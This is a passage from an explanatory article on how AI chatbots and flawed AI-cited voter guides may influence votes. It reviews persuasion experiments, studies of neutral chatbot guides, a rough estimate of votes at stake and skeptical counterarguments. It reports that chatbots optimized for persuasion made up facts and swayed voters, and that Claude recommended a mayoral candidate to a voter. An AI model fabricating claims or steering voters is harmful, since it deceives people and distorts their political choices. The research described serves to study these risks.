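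A companion study in Science examined what makes chatbots persuasive. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that the study had nearly 77,000 participants in the UK and 91,000 conversations. A research summary, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, lists 42,357 participants, so the larger figure may include some people more than once. The model the researchers had optimized most for persuasion moved people who disagreed with it by 25 points. About half of the effect in Britain lasted a month.

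In both studies, the chatbots persuaded people mainly through factual claims. When Lin and colleagues stopped their bot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. In the British study, extra training in persuasion and an instruction to include as many facts as possible increased persuasiveness the most. The more persuasive models were also less accurate. David Rand, a senior author on both papers, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

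This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. Bots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries in the Nature study, yet the pro-Trump bot moved Americans less than the pro-Harris bot did. Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

### Why a flawed voter guide is different

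A persuasion bot picks facts that favor one side and answers the voter's objections as they come up. Nobody has instructed the chatbots that cite the Ballot Brief to do this. They list facts about every candidate, and the site's known errors favor no particular candidate. For example, wrongly crediting Husted with supporting a bill might please one voter and annoy another.

But a flawed guide could still change votes the same way as a persuasion bot, by making factual claims. The bots in the experiments persuaded people even though some of their claims were false. A false statement about a candidate's position on rents could also persuade a voter, especially one who knows nothing else about the candidate. It would probably have less effect than a whole conversation in favor of one side, because it would be one statement among dozens.

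In another respect, a slanted guide might have an advantage over an open advocate. Participants in the Nature experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they could be on their guard, whereas someone who asks for a voter guide expects neutral help. It is unclear how much this matters. Waldron also describes a third paper, in which Rand and other researchers found that a chatbot's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even in people who thought it was a human expert. That suggests the arguments matter more than who seems to be making them.

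Some voters get advice directly from chatbots that no campaign controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Claude advised a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. If the pages a chatbot draws on are slanted, the slant could matter more in a recommendation like this than in a list of candidates, because the voter may never see the facts behind the recommendation.

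### Chatbots told to inform

Some experiments have tested neutral chatbots, which more closely resemble a voter guide. For their paper *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher enrolled 1,463 California voters in October 2024 and randomly gave each one either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered only from that guide. Each participant studied one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for drug and theft crimes.

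The chatbot group was 18% more accurate on questions that required reading further into the guide and answered them 10% faster, but it did no better on basic questions. Chatbot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to look into other measures when they had the chance. A week later, without either tool, the two groups scored about the same on a similar quiz. The researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

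That last result has little bearing on the Ballot Brief, because both groups had the same official information. The experiment tested whether a chatbot is a better way to read a good guide, not what happens when the guide is wrong. It was also too small to detect modest effects on votes. With about 730 people in each group and an evenly split vote, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 5 percentage points, even if nobody dropped out before Election Day.

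The other voter-guide experiment did find signs of an effect on people's choices. Stanford Impact Labs describes how researchers built an AI guide from Ballotpedia's data and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 elections. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. People with the AI guide chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party.

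Unless the guide changed people's policy preferences, it must have led some of them to choose different candidates. That is a good result when the guide is accurate, but a guide that wrongly lists a candidate as supporting rent control could lead a tenant to vote for someone who opposes it. Stanford Impact Labs does not report the size of the effect, and the team's current members include Ballotpedia's director of technology operations, so an independent replication would be useful.

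Learning more doesn't always change people's political choices. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party. A chatbot discussed with them where the parties stood on issues they cared about. They learned a great deal but were no more likely to start supporting a party. Supporting a party is a bigger step than choosing between two candidates, though, so the chatbot might still have affected their vote in a single election.

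Older research on voting advice applications, which use a questionnaire to match voters with parties, found stronger effects on votes. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, that found significant effects on turnout and vote choice but only modest gains in knowledge. It also cites a study of the 2006 Dutch election, in which 40% of voters used these tools. That study found a substantial effect on party choice, especially among undecided voters. But the Dutch voters chose to use the tools, perhaps because they were already thinking of switching parties, so the study may overstate the tools' effect.

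### A rough estimate of the votes at stake

Nobody has the data to estimate the Ballot Brief's effect properly, but multiplying rough guesses for each step gives a rough idea of its size. In Pew's October survey, 8% of adults used chatbots for election information, and about three-quarters of those wanted candidates' positions, or about 6% of adults. The table applies that figure to two invented races. In the House race, chatbots cite a voter guide with scattered errors as often as ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in September. In the city council race, they cite a partisan site that always favors one candidate, roughly as often as ChatGPT cited the pro-Democratic network in NPR's test.

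| Step | House race, scattered errors | Council race, consistent slant |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 300,000 | 5,000 |
| Voters who ask about the candidates (6%) | 18,000 | 300 |
| Answers that cite the site (22% and 50%) | 3,960 | 150 |
| Answers with an error or slant that matters (10% and 100%) | 396 | 150 |
| Votes that change (1 in 25 and 1 in 10) | about 16 | 15 |

The last row uses the rates from the US experiment and from the Canadian and Polish ones. Its figures are probably too high, because those bots were trying to persuade people. But the table also leaves out everyone who reads AI summaries in ordinary search results.

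In the House race, the 16 voters would switch in different directions, so their switches would mostly cancel out. In the council race, all 15 would switch to the same candidate, changing the margin by 30 votes, or 0.6 points. That would decide only a very close election, but council races are sometimes that close. A consistent slant in a small race is therefore more likely to change the result than careless errors in a large one.

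Effects this small are very hard to detect. An experiment could let one group's chatbot read the Ballot Brief and block the site from another group's. It would need almost 40,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in the vote. Researchers could test belief much more easily by showing voters the same chatbot answer with and without one of the site's errors, then asking them what they think of the candidate.

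### The skeptical case and local races

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Their main reason is that almost nothing persuades large numbers of voters. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on votes in general elections. They also cite a study in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect.

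Simon and Altay also doubt that chatbots' mistakes are a new kind of threat. Friends and relatives often get facts wrong, and people rarely change their politics as a result. Voters have party loyalties that often go back to their youth, and they hear about politics from many sources, which limits the effect of any one answer. They also point out that experimenters pay people to talk to chatbots, so the results may not apply to ordinary life.

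Rand says that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which many voters won't do. Caucus AI found that undecided voters were significantly less likely than committed ones to seek information through any of the channels in its poll, so the voters who are easiest to persuade may be the least likely to ask a chatbot.

The argument is strong for unwanted political ads but weaker for a voter guide, which the voter has asked for. It is also weaker for local elections than for presidential ones. Party loyalty can't help anyone choose between two Democrats in a primary or between candidates for a nonpartisan judgeship. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect applies to general elections, where most candidates have a party label. A chatbot can also repeat a mistake about a school board candidate to everyone who asks, while a friend's mistake reaches only a few people.

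Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could have a stronger effect in data voids, but they don't see why it would do better than authentic content even there. It could do better in many local races because there is hardly any authentic content, or because chatbots can't read it. The Massachusetts result also suggests that people are easier to persuade on less familiar questions. But Canadians and Poles moved by about 10 points in national elections they had surely heard plenty about, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

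None of the persuasion experiments involved a local candidate. A voter who knows nothing else about a race for county commissioner might accept any answer the chatbot gives, or might decide that one answer isn't enough and leave that race blank.
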